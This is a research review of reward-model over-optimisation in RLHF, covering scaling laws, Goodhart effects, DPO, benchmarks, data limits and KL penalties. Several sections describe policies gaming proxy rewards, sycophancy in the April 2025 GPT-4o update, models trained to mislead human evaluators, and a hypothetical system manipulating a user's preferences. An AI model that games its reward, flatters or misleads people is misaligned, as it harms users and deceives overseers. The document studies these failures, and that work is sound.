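The curve is a parabola in d, so a quarter of the peak's KL always gives three quarters of the peak's gain. In this example, 12 draws achieve about 75% of the gain from 1,400. Even 60,000 draws, well past the peak, lose only 7% of the best gain. The policy falls back to its starting quality at four times the peak's KL. Here that is 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws, so with constants like these, over-optimisation by best-of-n mostly wastes computation.

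Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well. This makes the best-of-n curve more credible than if they had fitted it after seeing all the data.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

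and its height is β times that distance. The ratio of the constants now sits in an exponent, which makes the peak very sensitive to them. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.20, it lies at about 55 nats. Raising β to 0.24 brings it down to 20 nats, whereas the same 20% increase would lower the best-of-n peak by less than a third. Small errors in the fit could therefore badly misplace the point at which a developer should stop training.

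The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues say it probably fails near the starting policy. They tried versions with a finite slope there, but these either extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

True quality began to decline later when the proxy reward model was larger. In best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size and only β fell as they grew, which makes the peak higher and moves it further from the reference. The distance in nats at which over-optimisation starts therefore depends on the size of the reward model.

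More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A proxy trained on 2,000 comparisons had a held-out loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The fitted constants followed no clean rule as the data grew, a gap that Aouad and colleagues' 2026 law on preference data is meant to fill.

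There was weak evidence that two proxy reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether that loss was due to model size or the amount of training data.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that size mattered little. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. They had thought it might over-optimise much faster, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

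### Different methods spend KL differently

Reinforcement learning needed a far higher KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also began to fall at a higher KL. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert puts the difference at about tenfold. Best-of-n always samples from the reference, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy produced by the previous step, so without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

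KL also counts every change in the probabilities, whether or not it affects quality. A policy that starts writing "do not" where the reference wrote "don't" moves away from the reference without necessarily changing either reward. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, so a KL budget that worked for best-of-n is almost no help in deciding where to stop a PPO run.

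The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reaches a higher peak gold reward. Within reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping early.

### Noise shrinks the gain, but blind spots reverse it

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of several ways this happens.

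Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward X̂ is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, and both are normally distributed. Among responses with proxy score x̂, the average gold reward is

$$\mu_X + \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2}\,(\hat{x} - \mu_X - \mu_Z)$$

where μ stands for a mean and σ² for a variance. If the signal and the noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A response that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points are luck. Selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors, so the proxy overstates the improvement.

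But the fraction is always positive, so if a policy moves towards higher scores and ignores everything else about the responses, its expected gold reward rises by the same fraction of every increase in proxy reward. Regressional Goodhart can slow this rise but can't reverse it. The measured gold reward did fall, so either the noise violates the formula's assumptions or something else caused the fall.

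Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, where a pattern that held in the training data fails at the extremes. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any that annotators compared, and past some length the answers get worse while their scores still rise. The researchers had seen such over-long answers in other experiments with the same set-up.

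The text may still resemble what the reference would write. The proxies were trained on the policy's own responses, but the highest-scoring of 60,000 draws is a rare kind of response that few training pairs would include.

On this reading, α reflects the discount for noise and β reflects the damage from blind spots. β falls as the proxy gets larger, which would mean that larger reward models have fewer blind spots. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments did not separate the two causes.

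Two other kinds of Goodhart effect matter less for these curves. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For instance, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like the effect of noise. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

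### Collecting new comparisons along the way

If blind spots cause the decline, new comparisons of the policy's current responses should postpone it. Gao and colleagues work out what their reinforcement-learning formula implies for k rounds of training, each with a fresh reward model and each covering a distance of d/k. Assuming that the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

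$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Retraining for k rounds adds βd log k to the formula for true quality, which reduces the damage linked to β but does not change the discount in α. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. The total would still grow without limit as k increased, so the formula cannot hold for every k.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from one round to the next, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust approach, although it left less room for optimisation. Distances do not accumulate when training restarts, so this approach departs from Gao and colleagues' second assumption.

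### The same curve without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods. They used about 92,000 comparisons to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven penalty strengths for each of three methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC (whose loss stops falling once the preferred response leads by a fixed margin). The gold standard was GPT-4's choice between the model's summary and one written by a person.

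Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The model had not yet seen any comparison twice, so the decline did not begin because it was memorising repeated examples. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest and declined almost immediately. IPO declined less than the other two methods, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline, which fits its fixed target for the gap between log ratios.

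Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL did about as well as the formula, so the results are better evidence for measuring distance as √KL than for the formula's logarithmic term.

Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline. A developer also could not find the peak from the usual training statistics, because for DPO and SLiC the training loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward had little relation to the win rate.

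Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the DPO loss, which leaves most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference gives equally often. The data contain two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives each of them once in a thousand times and otherwise gives C, because C appears in no comparison. In a real dataset, possible responses so outnumber comparisons that a policy can change in many ways without affecting the loss.

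A toy experiment produced the outcome that this argument shows is possible. A small recurrent network chose among three actions at each step. The researchers trained it on three demonstrations and then on one preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all tended to move substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, while the compared sequences lost probability. Results varied across repeated DPO runs, as expected from a loss with many equally good solutions.

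Some loss of probability on preferred responses is normal. Developers usually fine-tune the reference on those responses first, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates improved at first as this happened, then declined. The direct evidence for which responses gain the lost probability comes from the toy experiment, which used a single comparison, an extreme case. The later decline in win rates is better established, since it also appeared with DPO and SLiC on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a different dataset.

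### Newer models and human ratings

Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n design with recent models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, the proxies chose among up to 8,192 responses, which corresponds to about 8 nats. The researchers measured the highest gold reward that each proxy reached, so their results show more about the height of the peak than about the fall beyond it. They leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

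*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies on creative writing. The judges were language models that compared two stories, either answering immediately or reasoning first. The policies wrote new pairs of stories throughout training and learned from the judges' preferences with DPO. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge provided the gold standard as Elo ratings, which are calculated from the results of pairwise comparisons.

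Some runs reproduced the rise and fall. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a reasoning judge of the same size rose to a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end. That was lower than the 542 reached by a policy whose judge was of the same kind but had no training on gold labels.

Larger policies peaked sooner under the reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when training ended at about 460 steps. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly moved the peak. However, they located the peak by KL, and Raychev and colleagues located it by training step, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. I would treat the older finding as unsettled because it rests on only two policy sizes.

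Other runs never reached a decline. Under an answer-only judge, the weakest penalty tested gave the best result, and the peak gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. These policies were apparently still on the rising side of the curve, where a strong penalty only lowers quality.

People had seen over-optimisation before any of these experiments. Gao and colleagues describe it as frequently observed but not carefully measured, because human comparisons are expensive, and Rafailov and colleagues cite user studies of it. A newer test against human ratings covers only the beginning of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They derived the human gain from giving more weight to items with high proxy scores:

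$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} + B \cdot \mathrm{KL}$$

This formula has the same form as the best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β, but both constants come from ratings collected before any optimisation. A is √2 times the covariance of proxy and human scores, divided by the proxy's standard deviation. B depends on how good the items with extreme proxy scores are, with an adjustment for lopsided score distributions.

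Choi and colleagues estimated the constants on 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. Predictions that used both A and B were more accurate than those that used A alone, so average agreement between a proxy and people is not enough to forecast what optimisation will achieve. But they checked the predictions only up to 0.10 nats from the reference, and just choosing the better of two draws moves a policy 0.19 nats away. They also say that a negative B indicates slowing gains but does not predict a later fall.

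### What a learned gold standard misses

To trace the decline precisely with human judgments, people would have to judge responses from many points in a long training run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses GPT-4o instead, citing the usual problems with human evaluation, its cost and its lack of timely numerical feedback.

Learned models used as the standard of quality also make mistakes. For the riddle about holes and water, Gao and colleagues' gold model gave a muddled answer about potholes a score of 0.55, but gave the correct answer, a sponge, only 0.48. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. When they had a different, larger judge compare the best stories from answer-only and reasoning judges, it preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons,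 whereas the gold ratings, on the standard Elo scale, implied that side would win about three quarters of them.

Proxy and gold models often share an architecture and a family of pretraining data, so they may make the same errors. A policy that exploits a shared error raises both scores, and the measured gold score keeps rising after people would have seen a decline. Gao and colleagues also trained their proxies on noiseless labels, which probably made them better than human labels would have. Both effects suggest that quality peaks earlier in real training than in synthetic experiments, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than any distance read off it.

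Lambert describes an earlier check by Anthropic, which split its human comparisons in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. Anthropic then trained the policy against one model and scored it with both. A gap between the two scores reveals errors specific to one half of the data, but a bias shared by all the annotators would affect both models alike.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge a further source of over-optimisation that their design leaves out, the mismatch between what people choose and what they want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. In a more recent case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that agreed with almost anything users said. According to Lambert, its training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards.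 The updated model did well on offline benchmarks, and users preferred it in comparison tests. Some expert testers had said it felt off, but OpenAI had no test that tracked sycophancy before release. It withdrew the update three days after releasing it.

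## How far a reward model can be trusted away from its data

In comparison tests, users preferred the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. A reward model that perfectly predicted those users' choices would have given the update high scores. Whether a developer can trust a reward model therefore depends on what it is meant to measure and which responses it is scoring.

### Four meanings of trust

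The most common measure of a reward model is held-out accuracy. Developers train the model on some of the human comparisons and count how often it scores the preferred response higher in those they set aside. The held-out responses usually come from the same source as the training responses, so this accuracy measures performance on text similar to the training data.

On-policy accuracy is measured the same way, but on pairs of responses from the policy being trained. It can fall even when the reward model is frozen, because the policy's responses change.

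Accuracy at the top is a reward model's accuracy on only the responses with the very highest scores. Optimisation moves the policy towards those responses, but they may be so rare that they hardly affect average accuracy over ordinary pairs, even pairs from the current policy.

Finally, people may choose a response in a quick comparison and regret it after checking the facts or following the advice. A reward model's scores agree with considered judgement when they match what people would want on reflection. Even a model that perfectly predicts annotators' choices on any text could lack this agreement.

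A reward model with low held-out accuracy isn't always a bad one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) tested ten language models as reward models on a public Anthropic dataset of human comparisons. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores separate preferred from rejected responses (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Noisy labels may explain part of the shortfall. In one experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by their gold model's scores. 33.6% of the labels contradicted the gold model's ranking, so the gold model itself would have been only 66.4% accurate on them.

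A reward model can gain accuracy from features that a policy can exploit. Oprea and Bâra raised the best ROC-AUC to 0.84 by giving the reward models extra information, such as each response's length and whether it was a refusal. These features help predict people's choices, but a policy can easily make its responses longer without making them better, so some of the added accuracy might disappear under optimisation.

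### From 98% accuracy to 52%

Suppose that 1% of a reference policy's responses cite a study that doesn't exist. The reward model scores these responses 5 points above all the others, so it misranks any pair in which exactly one response has a fabricated citation. It ranks every other pair correctly, by tiny margins. The misranked pairs make up 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of pairs from the reference, so held-out accuracy is about 98%.

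Training the policy at β = 1 multiplies the odds of a fabricated citation by e⁵, about 148, and raises its share of responses from 1% to 60%. The new policy is only 2.09 nats from the reference. In 48% of pairs from the new policy, exactly one response has a fabricated citation, and the reward model ranks these pairs wrongly. The unchanged reward model's on-policy accuracy is therefore 52%, barely better than chance.

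More held-out comparisons from the reference would only confirm the 98%. People who compared responses from the trained policy would find the problem quickly.

Developers could still miss a rarer flaw. If only one response in a million had a fabricated citation, training at β = 1 would raise the share to about 0.015%, and the reward model's on-policy accuracy would stay almost perfect. At β = 0.25, the odds would rise by a factor of e²⁰, and 99.8% of responses would contain one. High accuracy on the current policy's responses is therefore weak evidence that the reward model will stay accurate when developers optimise the policy much harder.

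### Low average error and high regret

A policy's regret is the true reward it gives up compared with the best available policy. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward model's average error over the data is ε, and every possible response makes up at least a share m of the data. No single error can then exceed ε/m, because a larger one would push the average above ε by itself. A policy that always gives the top-scoring response therefore has a regret of at most 2ε/m, since the reward model can overrate that response by at most ε/m and underrate the best one by at most the same amount.

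This guarantee is almost useless for language models. If a prompt had only a million possible responses, m would be at most one in a million, and guaranteeing regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.00000005. Real prompts have far more possible responses.

A reward model whose average error on its data is at most ε, however small ε is, can still give the top score to a worthless response that makes up slightly less than ε of that data. A policy that maximises the score will then always give that response.

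Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove general versions of both results in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given data distribution, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. How much regret a given error allows depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the trained policy's responses.

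These are worst cases for a fully optimised policy, and real training may stop before the policy reaches a flaw in the reward model. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy gradient methods, which include PPO. In their simplest model, training strengthens each response at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the policy's current average score. An overrated response that the policy almost never gives therefore has very little influence at first.

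Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores on sufficiently rare responses barely affect a training run of a given length. How rare the responses must be depends exponentially on the length of the run, so the guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. It also does not cover best-of-n, which picks an overrated response whenever one appears among the samples.

The same rate explains why some errors help. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a decent one is worth 0.8 and everything else is worth −1, and the policy gives them 1%, 30% and 69% of the time. The average reward is −0.44, so the advantages of the best and decent responses are 1.44 and 1.24. The decent response is still reinforced 26 times as fast, because it is 30 times as common. The policy concentrates on it and can stall there for a very long time. A reward model that mistakenly scored the decent response −1 would prevent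 this stall.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still improve the policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives the policy's usual responses nearly equal scores. This can happen because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of training also depends on the gaps between them.

### What benchmarks predict about trained policies

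A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with responses known to be better or worse. Developers use benchmarks to choose a reward model because training a policy with every candidate would be expensive.

Early studies found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained on it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies after RLHF. In synthetic experiments, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's performance. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

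*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test built from 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. It covers six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to each question from seven other tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. But best-of-16 moves a policy only 1.84 nats from its reference, so this result is only weak evidence that the benchmark predicts results when a policy moves further.

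PPO results were harder to predict from benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores over nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a DPO model trained on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies. But well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored about the same, close to the DPO model.

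Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a top reward model rather than using the finished model. They reported the best checkpoint from each run, so their figures show peak quality but not any later decline.

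Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used a separate reward model as the gold standard. They measured the reward models' accuracy on the same prompts they used to train the language models, which should have made the gain in gold reward easier to predict. Even so, the rank correlation between accuracy and that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy was usually a better predictor when they didn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected responses scored below the policy's average, since training tends to make such responses rarer anyway. The correlations followed a similar pattern with accuracy on RewardBench 2.

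Two reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two generative reward models, which write an explanation before choosing between two responses. Their scores differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

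Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to reward models that make correct choices for the wrong reasons. In one example, a user describes a presentation that went badly. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply, but its explanation cites that reply's bulleted list. A policy trained on a preference for lists could learn to write lists instead of kind replies. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices had explanations that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

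This account is plausible, but evidence from two reward models can't establish it. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also judged whether others matched them, which may favour models that reason in a similar way. Qwen3-14B is also from the same family as the policy, and Malik and colleagues' results suggest that this alone could help.

Newer benchmarks may predict downstream performance better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more closely with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. For now, benchmark scores are useful for ruling out poor reward models. They are less useful for choosing among good ones, and they don't directly help a developer decide how far to move the policy.

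### How much gain the data can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons could support, even if a developer used them perfectly.

Their model has a large pool of possible responses. The gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. The reference policy picks a suitable response without regard to its reward, so its average reward is μ. A trained policy can use the comparisons in any way but may spend at most K nats of divergence. Its average gain over the reference, Δ, then satisfies

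$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives one limit from the divergence budget and another from the data. For the divergence limit, it uses a standard inequality for any function f and any distributions P and Q:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$$

Let P describe the trained policy's choices and Q the reference's, and set f = t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the reference, R is normally distributed, so the last term is t²σ²/2. The inequality becomes tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

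$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Since rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response, and choosing one gains nothing on average. An average of at most 2pM compared responses suit the prompt. Even a developer who knew these responses' exact rewards could gain no more than Z, the amount by which the best of them exceeds μ (or zero, if none does).

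The quantity e^{tZ} is at most 1 plus the sum of e^{t(R−μ)} over those responses. Its average is therefore at most (1 + 2pM)·e^{t²σ²/2}. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that e raised to an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, gives

$$t\,\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \log(1+2pM) + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

This has the same form as the divergence limit, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits hold, so the gain is at most the smaller of the two.

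The table shows the data limit for p = 0.01, meaning that one response in a hundred suits a given prompt.

| Comparisons (M) | Compared responses that suit the prompt (2pM) | Divergence the data can support (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 2.6 | 2.3σ |
| 4,800 | 96 | 4.6 | 3.0σ |
| 38,400 | 768 | 6.6 | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 6,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 60,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ |

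Increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million lets the data support about 2.3 more nats and raises the largest possible gain by only 12%. In this model, p measures how useful comparisons made for some prompts are for others, and nobody can observe it directly. Overestimating p tenfold would make the data seem to support about 2.3 nats more than they do.

The 8.7 nats are a ceiling on the useful divergence and may not be reachable. Aouad and colleagues also prove a lower bound by using M comparisons to compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which gives their full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, this covers 774 responses, of which about eight suit a given prompt. The best of eight normal draws is on average 1.4σ above the mean, far below the ceiling of 4.2σ. The upper and lower bounds come within a factor of √2 of each other only when M is extremely large. The proof's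 choice of pairs may not be the best for realistic amounts of data, so the attainable gain could lie anywhere between 1.4σ and 4.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in proportion to log(pM), and warn that a faster increase risks over-optimisation. But their theory does not predict the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proof is the average gold reward of each response given all the comparisons, so for any policy that relies on those comparisons, the expected gold reward equals the expected proxy reward. Raising K beyond what the data can support is then wasteful but harmless. Ordinary reward models have no such guarantee, and the paper cites a result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on a reward fitted in the usual way can fail.

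### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues' best-of-n experiment, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, also tests the predicted effect of M, the number of comparisons. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The researchers fitted the formula a + b·f(M) to the highest gold reward that each proxy reached, using four functions f. The table gives the share of variation (R²) that each fit explained in three of the ten settings. In the noisy settings, labels followed Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always favouring the response with the higher gold reward.

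| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results are good evidence that each extra comparison adds less than the one before, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M and log M differ by at most about 4% of the total rise when scaled to agree at both ends. Significance tests could not distinguish them in any of the four settings with the smallest proxy, although they did favour √log M for the larger proxies with exact labels.

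The researchers also replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of 8,192 sampled responses that approximates the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. The change made little difference to the fits.

Because a and b are free parameters, the experiment tests the shape of the curve but not the figure of 8.7 nats. It doesn't estimate p. The dataset grew only by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, always with 300 comparisons per prompt. Adding more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

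Real rewards also differ from those in the theory. The researchers examined the distribution of gold scores for four prompts, and all four were skewed rather than normal. More importantly, similar responses tend to have similar quality, so a reward model can learn about a response that nobody compared. The theory rules this out by assuming independence, which could make its ceiling too low for real reward models. The experiment also used another reward model in place of people, so it could not reveal errors in human judgement.

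### When human judgement is the proxy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give people the answer they want to hear instead of the accurate one. A sycophantic model may praise a poem more when the user claims to have written it, or abandon a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that RLHF made models more likely to repeat a user's view, and that larger models did so more.

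In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced part of the problem to the human comparisons used to train reward models. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a truthful one. In such cases, the reward model has predicted people's choices correctly, so more comparisons of the same kind would teach it the same preference more accurately.

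Training can also make a policy's answers harder for people to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered questions about long passages or solved programming problems. RLHF did not make the model better at either task, but it made its answers more convincing. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

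This weakens the case for relying on fresh labels of the policy's current responses. Fresh labels correct a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar text, but they don't help if people misjudge the same text. Giving annotators more time or better ways to check answers could help, at least on questions that have a correct answer.

Some questions have no such answer, because the policy may change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob would rate this influence at −100. Once he believes the theories, he rates any further influence at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, the best policy over any period longer than two steps is to keep influencing him.

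Using only Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep feeding him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count. All eight either reward some undesirable influence or are so cautious that the system often does nothing. "What people want on reflection" may therefore have no single definition for a reward model to match. The difficulty is greatest for systems that interact with the same person over a long time, and much smaller for a single factual answer.

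### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update, shows how human approval can mislead developers. It reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The reward based on users' ratings was one of several changes, along with new uses of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they caused the problem. The ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not report a separate test of how much each change contributed to the problem, so the exact contributions are uncertain.

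The users who liked the update before its release had judged the new model's own responses, so their tests did not have the mismatch in the fabricated-citation example, where people had judged only the reference's responses. But what they liked in a brief trial differed from what OpenAI, and many users, wanted from the model on reflection.

OpenAI chose to release an update that looked good on its measurements, despite its expert testers' doubts. It later tried to limit the harm by changing the model's system prompt, and then restored the previous version.

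ChatGPT's wide use made the mistake more serious. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter note about the withdrawal, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that one default personality couldn't suit them all.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when the evidence for them is only qualitative and comparison tests look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update.

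## Whether limiting KL divergence protects against reward errors

Developers rarely know where a reward model's mistakes lie, so most of them limit how far the policy can move from its reference. The usual argument for this is that a reward model is accurate on responses like those the reference gives, since its training data came from similar responses. A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference still gives mostly such responses, so its scores should be accurate too, and a higher score should mean a better policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes protecting against reward errors as the main purpose of the KL penalty in RLHF, and then proves that the argument can fail.

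A reward model that is accurate on average near the reference policy can still make a very large error on a very rare response. Limiting KL divergence does limit how much more common such responses can become. By Pinsker's inequality, no set of responses can gain more than √(KL/2) in probability. At 0.08 nats, for example, no kind of response can become more than 20 percentage points more common. But this doesn't guarantee a small average error, which depends on how large the errors are as well as how often they occur.

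### A small divergence with a large error

Suppose the reference gives a certain response once in a million times. The trained policy gives it once in a hundred times and keeps all other responses in their old proportions. The KL divergence is

$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

Training can raise a response's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred with less than half the KL divergence produced by choosing the better of two draws from the reference. If the reward model overrates that response by 1,000 points, the error adds 0.001 to the reference's average score and 10 to the trained policy's. A training chart would then show a large increase in reward with almost no increase in KL divergence.

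Limiting KL divergence gives some protection when reward errors are bounded. If the largest and smallest errors differ by B, Pinsker's inequality implies that the policy's average error differs from the reference's by at most B√(KL/2). This bound is a fifth of B at 0.08 nats. At 2 nats it reaches B, which is no restriction because the average errors can never differ by more than that. The policy in the earlier example that fabricated citations in 60% of its responses was only 2.09 nats from its reference.

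### Heavy and light tails

A reward error or a score is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), with a > 0, as t grows. Kwa and his co-authors prove that if the scores of the reference policy's outputs are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any number M and any positive number ε, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

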